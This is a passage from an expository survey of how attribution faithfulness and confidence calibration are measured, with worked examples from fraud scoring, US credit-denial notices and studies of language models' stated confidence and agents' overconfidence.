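Some attribution methods have an advantage because they compute nearly the same thing as the test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives the example of a method that sets parts of a text to zero and records how the prediction changes. In theory, no other method can beat it on a deletion test that measures the same change. The paper instead counts how often the predicted class flips, which weakens the advantage. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does the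 opposite and optimises its rankings directly for the area under the two curves. Unless the test is sound, a high score then shows only that the optimisation worked.

#### Why deletion misleads

The most serious objection to deletion is that it produces inputs unlike anything in the model's training data, such as a photograph with a third of its pixels painted grey or a payment without a country or an amount. The model's scores for such inputs are unreliable. When the score falls, the cause may be the loss of an important feature or the strangeness of the altered input. Sara Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in 2019, and Sarpong and Commey conclude from their work that strangeness can account for all of an attribution's apparent faithfulness.

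A deletion test can also reject a faithful attribution. Suppose a fraud model has seen blank fields only in clumsy attempts at fraud. Deleting the suspicious country might then raise the fraud score, even if the attribution correctly identified the country as a reason for the original score.

### Retraining without the features, or training with gaps

Hooker and colleagues proposed a solution to the problem called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). A researcher removes the top-ranked features from every example, trains a new model on what is left, and compares its loss of accuracy with that of a model trained after random removals. Because the new model is trained on inputs with gaps, such inputs are no longer unlike its training data.

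Retraining creates other difficulties, which *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) sets out. Each point on the curve requires another round of training. The pattern of removed features can reveal the correct answer to the new model. If two features carry the same information, removing one does not reduce accuracy, even when the original model relied on it entirely. A later version of ROAR handles such duplicates by recomputing the attribution after each removal, but it still has to retrain the model each time. Above all, the test measures a different model, so an auditor who asks why the bank's model declined a payment learns how its replacement performs without the removed features.

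Madsen and colleagues therefore include texts with hidden words when training the model that will actually be used. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to classify texts, and in half of each training batch they replaced a random share of the words, from none to all, with a mask symbol. After checking statistically that the finished model's internal activations for masked texts looked normal, they could run a deletion test on it without retraining. Across 16 datasets, attribution methods that hide words were generally more faithful than methods based on gradients.

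The company Guide Labs extended the idea from fine-tuning to all of a language model's training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that learns by filling in masked words. Through this training the mask comes to mean "no information here", and it serves as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. Training supplies only the two ends of the line from mask to word, although the paper describes the whole line as familiar to the model. The points in between are numerical blends of a mask and a word. Replacing a word outright with the mask avoids this problem.

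The main drawback is that a developer must plan for the test before training or fine-tuning, so masking does not help with a model already in use. Masking may also reduce performance. Steerling-8B scored on average within about 10% of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison covers the entire design, which also routes predictions through named concepts, so it does not isolate the effect of masking.

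A bank could apply the same principle by blanking random fields while training a fraud model, so that the model learns to score a payment whose country is unknown. That would make the deletion test fairer, though the bank would still have to decide whether deletion is the right thing to test.

### Measures that pick different winners

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the features. Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, also tests the size of the shares. If *I* is a change subtracted from the input, the shares φ predict that the score will fall by Σφᵢ*I*ᵢ. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

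infidelity = average of [Σφᵢ*I*ᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − *I*))]²

Lower infidelity is better, but which method scores lower can depend on which changes the researcher includes in the average. For the earlier fraud score of 10 + 30a + 20b + 40ab, SHAP gave shares of 50 and 40. The gradient gave 70 and 60, which are also the amounts the score falls when *a* or *b* is removed alone. If the test includes only these two removals, the gradient has an infidelity of 0 and SHAP has 400. Removing both lowers the score by 90, which is what SHAP's shares add up to, while the gradient's add up to 130. With all three changes weighted equally, SHAP's infidelity is 267 and the gradient's is 533.

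Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed two other measures in 2020, for explanations that name the parts of the input that mattered. Sufficiency is the fall in the model's score when only the named parts remain, and comprehensiveness is the fall when they are removed. A good explanation has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness, but the two measures can conflict even for an input with only three parts, *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose the score is 0.9 with all three, 0.85 with *a* alone, 0.3 with *c* alone, 0.8 with *b* and *c*, and 0.4 with *a* and *b*. Naming only *a* is then better on sufficiency (0.05 against 0.5), while naming *a* and *b* is better on comprehensiveness (0.6 against 0.1).

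| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "*a*" | 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| "*c*" | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank the two explanations differently, though both rankings rest on true statements about the model. "*a*" is better by sufficiency, because *a* alone nearly reproduces the score, but "*c*" is better by comprehensiveness, because the score collapses without *c* and hardly changes without *a*.

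This model is slightly odd, since adding *b* to *a* lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.4. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the conflict does not depend on such oddities. They construct a model with four features in which adding a feature never lowers the score, and compare three attributions of the same output, which has a score of 20:

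| Two top-ranked features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution wins on one measure. A developer who is free to choose the measure can therefore also choose the winner.

#### Three choices inside every measure

Shanklin and colleagues trace the conflicts to three choices:

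- **Comparison:** which altered inputs to run the model on
- **Assessment:** what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
- **Aggregation:** how to combine the results into one number

Eight published measures can be described by the comparisons they make between the model's outputs on original and altered inputs, the result they count as favourable, and how they combine the results. Comprehensiveness makes one comparison, removing the parts of the input that the attribution names, and counts a fall in the score as favourable. Infidelity makes many comparisons and averages the squared errors, counting a small error as favourable. ROAR does not fit this description because it changes the model as well as the input.

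They argue that the measures disagree because the word "faithful" leaves these choices open. An explanation that names the country and the amount may mean that the decision depended on them, or that they would have been enough to produce it. No measurement can settle whether the explanation is accurate until someone specifies which meaning is intended, and that should depend on how the explanation will be used. An analyst who has just found a travel notice needs to know about dependence, that is, whether the block would remain if the country were no longer suspicious. An explanation could score highly on a measure of sufficiency and still mislead her about this.

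### The reasons in a US credit denial

Shanklin and colleagues apply their scheme to lending, where faithfulness is a legal duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. The official interpretation requires that these "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The purposes of this duty include deterring discrimination, by forcing lenders to state their grounds, and helping applicants correct errors and improve their chances.

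The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that lenders' duty to give accurate reasons applies in full when they use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, and a 2026 rule changed other parts of Regulation B, but neither removed the duty. The official interpretation of Regulation B does not prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, and lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

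The case study examines a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed in 2022 and the bank later applied to patent. The procedure groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with the profile of an approved applicant. A form of SHAP then divides the difference in score among the factors, and the notice lists those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to choosing the notice that scores highest on one measure of faithfulness. They then ask whether the law and its purposes support that measure.

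A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the baseline should fairly clearly be someone who only just qualified. One example method in the official interpretation similarly compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a baseline, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every input.

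Interactions between features are harder to attribute faithfully. In a hypothetical case, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Past late payments independently add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP assigns 2 points to each of the interacting factors, so a notice that lists the two largest reasons includes only the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed one. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

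Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If the model adds a penalty when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of it to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a rule that handles both cases. They conclude that a lender has to justify using SHAP shares to choose which reasons to list first. They did not examine real notices, so the example shows how a computed list can mislead an applicant but not how often this happens.

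### Disagreement between methods, and agreement

Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks to see how much they disagree. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Two analysts who review the same payment using different attribution methods may therefore start by checking different things.

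Attribution methods with different built-in choices measure different things, so Sarpong and Commey recommend first confirming that both methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same features, use the same baseline, and have run long enough for their estimates to settle. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real conflict. A bank that shows its analysts only one method avoids confusing them, but they can't see when another method would have ranked the reasons differently.

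Small changes to the input can alter an attribution too, and some researchers test how robust methods are to such changes. Robustness differs from faithfulness, since an attribution that never changed would be perfectly robust but useless. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the usual tests penalize the attribution method for weaknesses of the network. When they added slight random noise to an image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies, so a faithful attribution would be expected to change. They propose comparing attributions only between inputs that receive nearly the same score.

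Agreement between attribution methods may not show that they are faithful, because the methods may share the same error. An experiment on a language model's internals suggests that this can happen. Some earlier researchers had treated agreement as evidence of faithfulness, reasoning that two unfaithful methods would be unlikely to agree by chance.

### Attribution inside a language model

An internal feature of a language model is a recurring pattern in its activations, ideally one with a recognisable meaning such as praise. Researchers extract these features with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used SHAP to estimate which features mattered, then altered the features and observed the effects.

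They worked with GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, and a set of 32,768 features from one of its layers. The texts were single sentences from film reviews. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train two simple classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to tell from the features whether a sentence is positive or negative.
2. Use SHAP and other methods to attribute the classifiers' outputs to the features.
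3. Strengthen each of 116 selected features inside GPT-2 itself, and measure how far its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word shifts.
4. Correlate the attributions with the measured shifts, once by size and once by direction.

| Classifier | Attribution | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | The classifier's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
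| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |

SHAP gave a weak indication of which features mattered and no reliable indication of whether they pushed GPT-2 towards praise or criticism. But when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the analysis on sets of 20 features with several random seeds, no correlation survived the correction for multiple comparisons. For the neural network, the attributions from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than with the measured effects.

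These attributions were averages over many sentences. SHAP values for individual sentences matched the direction of the effects better, but the correlations were only about 0.1. They also seemed better at identifying the important features, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers excluded features that were inactive in the sentence.

The researchers also tested SHAP on sentences they had edited themselves, so they knew what had changed. They either added a clause expressing a sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the only word that expressed a sentiment in a sentence. When one feature had been changed by the edit and another had not, SHAP ranked the changed feature higher 79% of the time after an addition, but only 52% of the time after a deletion, where guessing would give 50%.

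The experiment supports only limited conclusions about SHAP in general, because the researchers used SHAP to explain the classifiers but measured effects on GPT-2. A perfectly faithful account of a classifier would still correlate poorly with those effects if GPT-2 used the features differently. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using SHAP on a classifier to learn how a language model works than against SHAP's faithfulness to the classifier. This mismatch matters less for the finding that methods can agree without being right, because all of them explained the same classifier and all were poor guides to GPT-2. The experiment also covered only one small model, one layer and one task.

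### Flaws that nobody was looking for

Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model so that they know its correct explanation. An auditor who reviews thousands of past decisions needs attributions to reveal flaws she has not thought of, which is harder than confirming a suspicion. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether attributions can do this, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

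In one test, researchers added an irrelevant visual cue, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, to every training image of one class so that the network learned to rely on it. To verify the flaw, they added the cue to other images. They counted a network as flawed if this switched more than 85% of its predictions to that class, and as sound if no cue switched more than 10%. They then computed heatmaps with four gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients, and scored their resemblance on an index where 1 means identical.

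When the tag was visible in a hand X-ray, the flawed network's heatmaps were fairly similar to a perfect map of the tag, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81. But the sound network's heatmaps for tagged images scored 0.46 to 0.61, even though that network ignored the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it. None of the methods reliably showed that a network relied on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

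An auditor who does not know about the tag may see only images without it, and a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is not there. The heatmaps of the flawed and the sound network did differ on such images, but the auditor would have no sound copy of the network for comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For flawed models, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with heatmaps, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible irrelevant signals. Heatmaps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. Only people who had both a warning and an explanation that scored named concepts such as "stripes", instead of a heatmap, tended to reject it, with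 a median of 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputed such a broad conclusion and argued that some types of explanation may be able to detect unknown flaws. It proposed a score for comparing all types on this task. Adebayo and colleagues also tested only images, so the results may differ for other kinds of data. They report that in work on text by Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues, success in finding planted shortcuts depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset. Planted flaws are also simpler than many real ones, so a method that finds them may still miss subtler problems in a working system.

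Tables of payments have an advantage over images because every feature has a name. An auditor can notice that an attribution gives a large share to the hour of the payment even if she had not suspected the hour beforehand, much as Ribeiro and colleagues noticed the word "Posting". She cannot find a flaw this way if no column represents it, for example if the bank's past investigators wrongly labelled one group's payments as fraud. The attribution would then give shares to ordinary-looking columns such as amount and country, even if it were entirely faithful to the model.

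Adebayo and colleagues advise starting from a hypothesis. The auditor picks a suspected feature, collects cases that contain it, and computes attributions for the outcome the feature is thought to favour. Because their experiment produced false alarms, she should then change the feature and rerun the model to see whether the decision changes. This requires access to the model, which is especially important because a provider can make attributions look innocent.

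## How confidence estimates are made and how well they match outcomes

A confidence estimate is easier to test than an attribution because it can eventually be checked against outcomes. Once a bank's investigators have settled 1,000 payments that scored 0.87, the bank can check whether about 870 were fraudulent. An attribution such as "new country, +0.38" has no outcome to compare it with. But an estimate can pass this test without helping the analyst identify which decisions are wrong.

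### Where the number comes from

A classifier, such as a fraud model, computes a raw score *z* for each possible answer. It usually turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature *T* is 1 unless the developer changes it. If the raw scores for "fraud" and "genuine" are 4 and 0, the model gives fraud a probability of 98%, which serves as the confidence estimate. The formula does not ensure that 98% of payments given this probability are fraudulent, and neural networks often give probabilities that are too high.

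Temperature scaling is a common correction. The developer takes cases with known outcomes that the model did not see in training, tries different values of *T*, and keeps the one that makes the probabilities fit the outcomes best. A temperature of 2 would lower the 98% to 88%. The answer with the highest raw score still has the highest probability at any temperature.

A language model computes a probability for each token, a word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "C" can be used much like a classifier's output. Confidence is harder to estimate for free text, because a model may spread its probability over several wordings of one answer, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*). Most leading models also do not consistently give users these probabilities, according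 to Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*.

Developers without access to the model's probabilities can ask it the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers agree, the estimate is 80%. This takes ten runs per decision, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will get an estimate of 100% for a wrong answer. The method also depends on randomness in the model's output. A typical fraud classifier returns the same score on every run, so a bank would have to compare several separately trained models.

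The method that needs the least extra computation is to ask the language model for a percentage. It works with any model and adds only a few words to the output, but the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, which differs from how often the model itself is right.

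### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single number. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate α, such as 10%, and proceeds as follows:

1. Collect *n* past cases with known outcomes that the model did not see in training.
2. For each case, compute a misfit, for instance 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
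3. Sort the misfits from small to large and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 cases and α = 10%, this is the 900th.
4. For a new case, list every answer whose misfit would be no larger than that value.

The set then contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the new case comes from the same source as the old ones and the order of the cases carries no information. The misfit of the new case's true answer is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions among the sorted misfits, so it falls within the first 900 at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which produces larger sets. For a payment, the set might contain "fraud", "genuine" or both. If it contains both, the analyst can see that the model's output did not settle the case.

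The guarantee holds only on average across cases. Suppose nine payments in ten are domestic, and the sets contain the truth for 94% of domestic payments but only 54% of foreign ones. The average is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%, which meets the guarantee, but an analyst who reviews foreign payments gets sets that miss the truth 46% of the time.

No method can extend the guarantee to each individual payment without further assumptions. If a payment has a combination of features that never occurred before, there is no record of outcomes for it, so its true chance of fraud could be anything. To meet the guarantee for every such payment, the method would have to list both answers most of the time, which would make the sets useless. A bank can obtain the 90% guarantee for foreign and domestic payments separately by running the procedure on each group, but this requires enough past cases from each,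 and the 90% is still an average within the group.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence estimates are calibrated if they match how often the outputs are right. For example, 80% of the outputs given 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well the estimates rank right outputs above wrong ones, regardless of the exact confidence values. Researchers commonly use three measures. In the formulas, pᵢ is the confidence stated for output *i*, and yᵢ is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong.

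- **Brier score** = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)². This is the average squared error, so lower is better. It depends on both calibration and discrimination.
- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** = Σ (n_b/N) × |average confidence in band *b* − share right in band *b*|. The researcher groups the *N* outputs into bands of similar confidence, with n_b outputs in each, and averages the gaps. Zero is perfect.
- **AUROC** = the probability that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

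Two invented systems, each right 90% of the time, show how far the measures can diverge:

| System | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 90% for every output | 0.09 | 0 | 0.5 |
| States 60% when right and 59% when wrong | 0.18 | 0.42 | 1 |

The system that always reports its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot help an analyst find errors. The other system's percentages are far too low, yet an analyst who reviewed every decision marked 59% would find all the errors without reviewing any correct decisions. The first system still has the better Brier score and ECE.

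Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability is the squared gap between stated and observed frequencies, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much the success rate differs between confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate. If the confidence estimate is always equal to average accuracy, reliability and resolution are both zero.

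The ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bands. With a single band, a system whose confidence scores are 20 points too high on half its outputs and 20 points too low on the other half has an ECE of zero. Lin and colleagues report that the choice of bands can change which of two methods looks better.

### A worked case: 87 open conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested the language model ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on mathematical problems thought to be unsolved. The model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50% likely to be within its reach, and stated a probability of success for each. It then worked on all of them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded eight problems that had already been solved and five that had faulty wording. The model solved nine of the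 remaining 87, with proofs checked in the program Lean.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Share solved | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 0.230 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 0.124 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 0.107 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.041 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.010 |

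Each band's contribution is its gap multiplied by its share of the 87 problems. For the lowest band, that is 0.477 × 42/87 = 0.230. The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.513. Because the stated chance was too high in every band, the ECE equals the mean stated chance (0.617) minus the overall success rate (0.103), apart from rounding.

The AUROC compares each of the nine solved problems with each of the 78 unsolved ones, which makes 702 pairs. If problems in the same band count as ties, the solved problem ranks higher in 507.5 pairs, or 72%. Khaitan and colleagues used the individual percentages instead and got an AUROC of 0.714. The ranking therefore had some practical value. The model solved 23.5% of the 17 problems rated at 75% or more, compared with 7.1% of the others.

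The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by stating 50% every time. Most of the loss came from the reliability term, which is about 0.267 when Murphy's formula is applied to the five bands. Uncertainty adds 0.093, and resolution subtracts only 0.010. Someone who knew the success rate in advance and stated 10.3% for every problem would have scored 0.093 with an ECE of zero, but those estimates would not have helped a mathematician choose among the problems.

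Nine successes are too few to measure the quality of the ranking precisely. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.91 for the AUROC. Some of the problems also had similar solutions. The study covers only the upper half of the scale, because the model had excluded everything it rated below 50%.

### What rescaling can repair

Dividing every stated chance by six would lower the average from 0.617 to 0.103. With the same five groups of problems, the ECE would fall from 0.513 to about 0.065. The AUROC would stay at 0.714, because dividing by six leaves the problems in the same order. Any rescaling that preserves this order can correct the system's overall confidence, but it can't move a wrong output below a right one. The figure of 0.065 is also optimistic because the divisor comes from the same problems used to test it, so a fair test would need new problems.

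Temperature scaling could not have made this correction. With two possible outcomes, it moves every probability towards 50% but never past it, and all of the model's estimates were already 50% or more. Platt scaling, an older method, can also shift the whole scale up or down, so it could have reached 10%.

With more than two possible answers, temperature scaling can slightly change how cases rank by confidence, but it mainly raises or lowers the scores overall. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) compares several methods on Llama 3.1 8B, including one labelled "TS", apparently temperature scaling. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, TS cut the ECE from 0.386 to 0.154 and left the AUROC unchanged at 0.794. On TriviaQA, where the ECE was already low at 0.046, TS barely changed calibration, and the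 AUROC fell from 0.532 to 0.505.

A better ranking requires information that the original number lacked, and some of it may already exist inside the model. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested a probe, a small predictor that reads a network's internal activations. The probe was better calibrated than the model's stated percentage and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Such a probe is an option for a company that runs its own model, but not for a customer who receives only text.

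### Stated confidence in recent language models

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a benchmark of 200 multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times and requesting an answer and a probability. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of ¼ × 0.75² + ¾ × 0.25² = 0.1875.

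Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score of the 15 models, 0.103 (lower is better). Five models did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one.

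The paper treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but the score also improves with accuracy. A model that answered 90% of the questions correctly and reported 100% confidence every time would score 0.100, better than all 15 models, although its confidence would never distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. The benchmark does show that five models' confidence percentages were worse than an uninformative 25%. Its ranking of the models is harder to interpret because they also differed in accuracy.

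The 15 models do not include newer ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested both on questions about images of charts and tables, with 102 scored answers per model:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |

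GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5's was too low. Gemini 3.1 Pro overstated its accuracy by 13.5 points, although its preview version had tied for the best score on ConfidenceBench. A good result on one kind of question is weak evidence of a good result on another. These averages also don't measure discrimination, which would be hard to measure here because the two newer models gave so few wrong answers.

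Part of the overconfidence comes from how companies train assistants. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but also raised the ECE of the token probabilities by 0.131. Asking the models to state their confidence as a percentage did not avoid the problem.

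The models also gave an answer higher confidence when the conversation presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. The difference averaged between 16 and 27 points, depending on how the researchers obtained the estimate. A developer can therefore reduce overconfidence without retraining by presenting the answer as the user's before asking for a percentage. However, lower percentages improve the calibration of any overconfident model, so the improvement does not prove that they separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

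### Hard questions, and confidence without a signal

Overconfidence tends to grow with difficulty. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one task, the models received a person's sex and minimum age, predicted the age at death, and estimated the chance that the prediction was within a given number of years of the actual age. US life tables supplied the true chance. When the prediction had to be within one year, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, compared with a true chance of 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their confidence averaged 80.5%, compared with a true chance of 92.0%.

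People show the same pattern. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise, which makes confidence follow difficulty only loosely, so it falls too little when a task gets harder and rises too little when it gets easier. An overseer therefore sees the most inflated confidence scores on the cases where errors are most common. For the models that reason at length before answering, stated confidence correlated with the true chance at 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the others.

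Newer models show a smaller effect in the same direction. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their chance of completing computer tasks from the description alone. GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on an easier set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough for a consumer device, overestimated its success rate by 38 and 41 points. On one task, both models estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

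Stated confidence may also carry no information about a particular answer. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match each of three short texts to one of three authors, described by age and sex. The texts went against stereotype, since the youngest author wrote the most formal one. The accuracy and confidence figures below come from the version of the task without background information, while the correlations pool four versions.

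| Model | Share right | Average confidence | Correlation of confidence with being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.015 |

GPT-5.6 Sol comes close to the invented system that always states its average accuracy. Its average confidence matched its accuracy, but its confidence in an answer was unrelated to whether that answer was right. For three other models, higher confidence went with more errors, so a reviewer who checked only their least confident answers would have checked the ones less likely to be wrong. Lee tested only three texts, chosen to mislead, and the repeated answers to them are not independent. The study shows that confidence can fail in this way on a task, but not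 how often it does.

Sánchez similarly reports that agents searching a folder of financial documents stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, though several of the paper's conclusions depend on how it graded the answers. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* found that models whose estimates looked well calibrated were still inconsistent, giving lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time.

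### Agents that act over many steps

An agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as reading files, running programs and revising its work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 software repairs. A second agent built on the same model then estimated each attempt's chance of success, either from the task alone or after inspecting the finished repair.

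| Model | Repairs that worked | Average estimate after inspection | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished repair did not improve the ranking and may have made it worse, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the estimate before the attempt was 45% and came with a correct description of the main risk. After inspection, the estimate rose to 82%, but the repair failed.

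Confidence estimates made during the work were no better at warning of failure. Confidence fell during 71% of the GPT runs and 97% of the Claude runs, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Agreement between models was also a poor sign of accuracy. Before the attempts, all three models agreed on whether they would succeed or fail for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

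An instruction to look for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but more than doubled the cost per repair. For GPT, the instruction reduced confidence by nearly the same amount on good and bad repairs. Platt scaling of the original estimates brought the ECE down to 0.01 without extra inspection. However, GPT's AUROC was only 0.58, so the rescaled estimates were of little use for identifying failures despite being almost perfectly calibrated.

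#### Why step confidences do not multiply

Even perfectly calibrated confidences for each step of a task do not determine the probability that the whole task succeeds. A developer might multiply the step confidences, which for ten steps at 95% each gives 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, but this is correct only if the steps fail independently. If the only possible failure is a misreading at the start that ruins all ten steps, the task succeeds 95% of the time. If no two steps ever fail together, it succeeds only 50% of the time.

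For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the exact relation:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. Suppose one coin toss decides both steps. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying their probabilities gives 25%. If both steps succeed on heads, ρ is 1 and the true chance that both succeed is 50%. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, ρ is −1 and that chance is zero.

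An early error often causes later ones, which makes ρ positive and the product too low. Stated step confidences are usually too high, which makes the product too high, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel. The calculation also assumes that one failed step ruins the task, but an agent that notices a failed command and tries again can still succeed.

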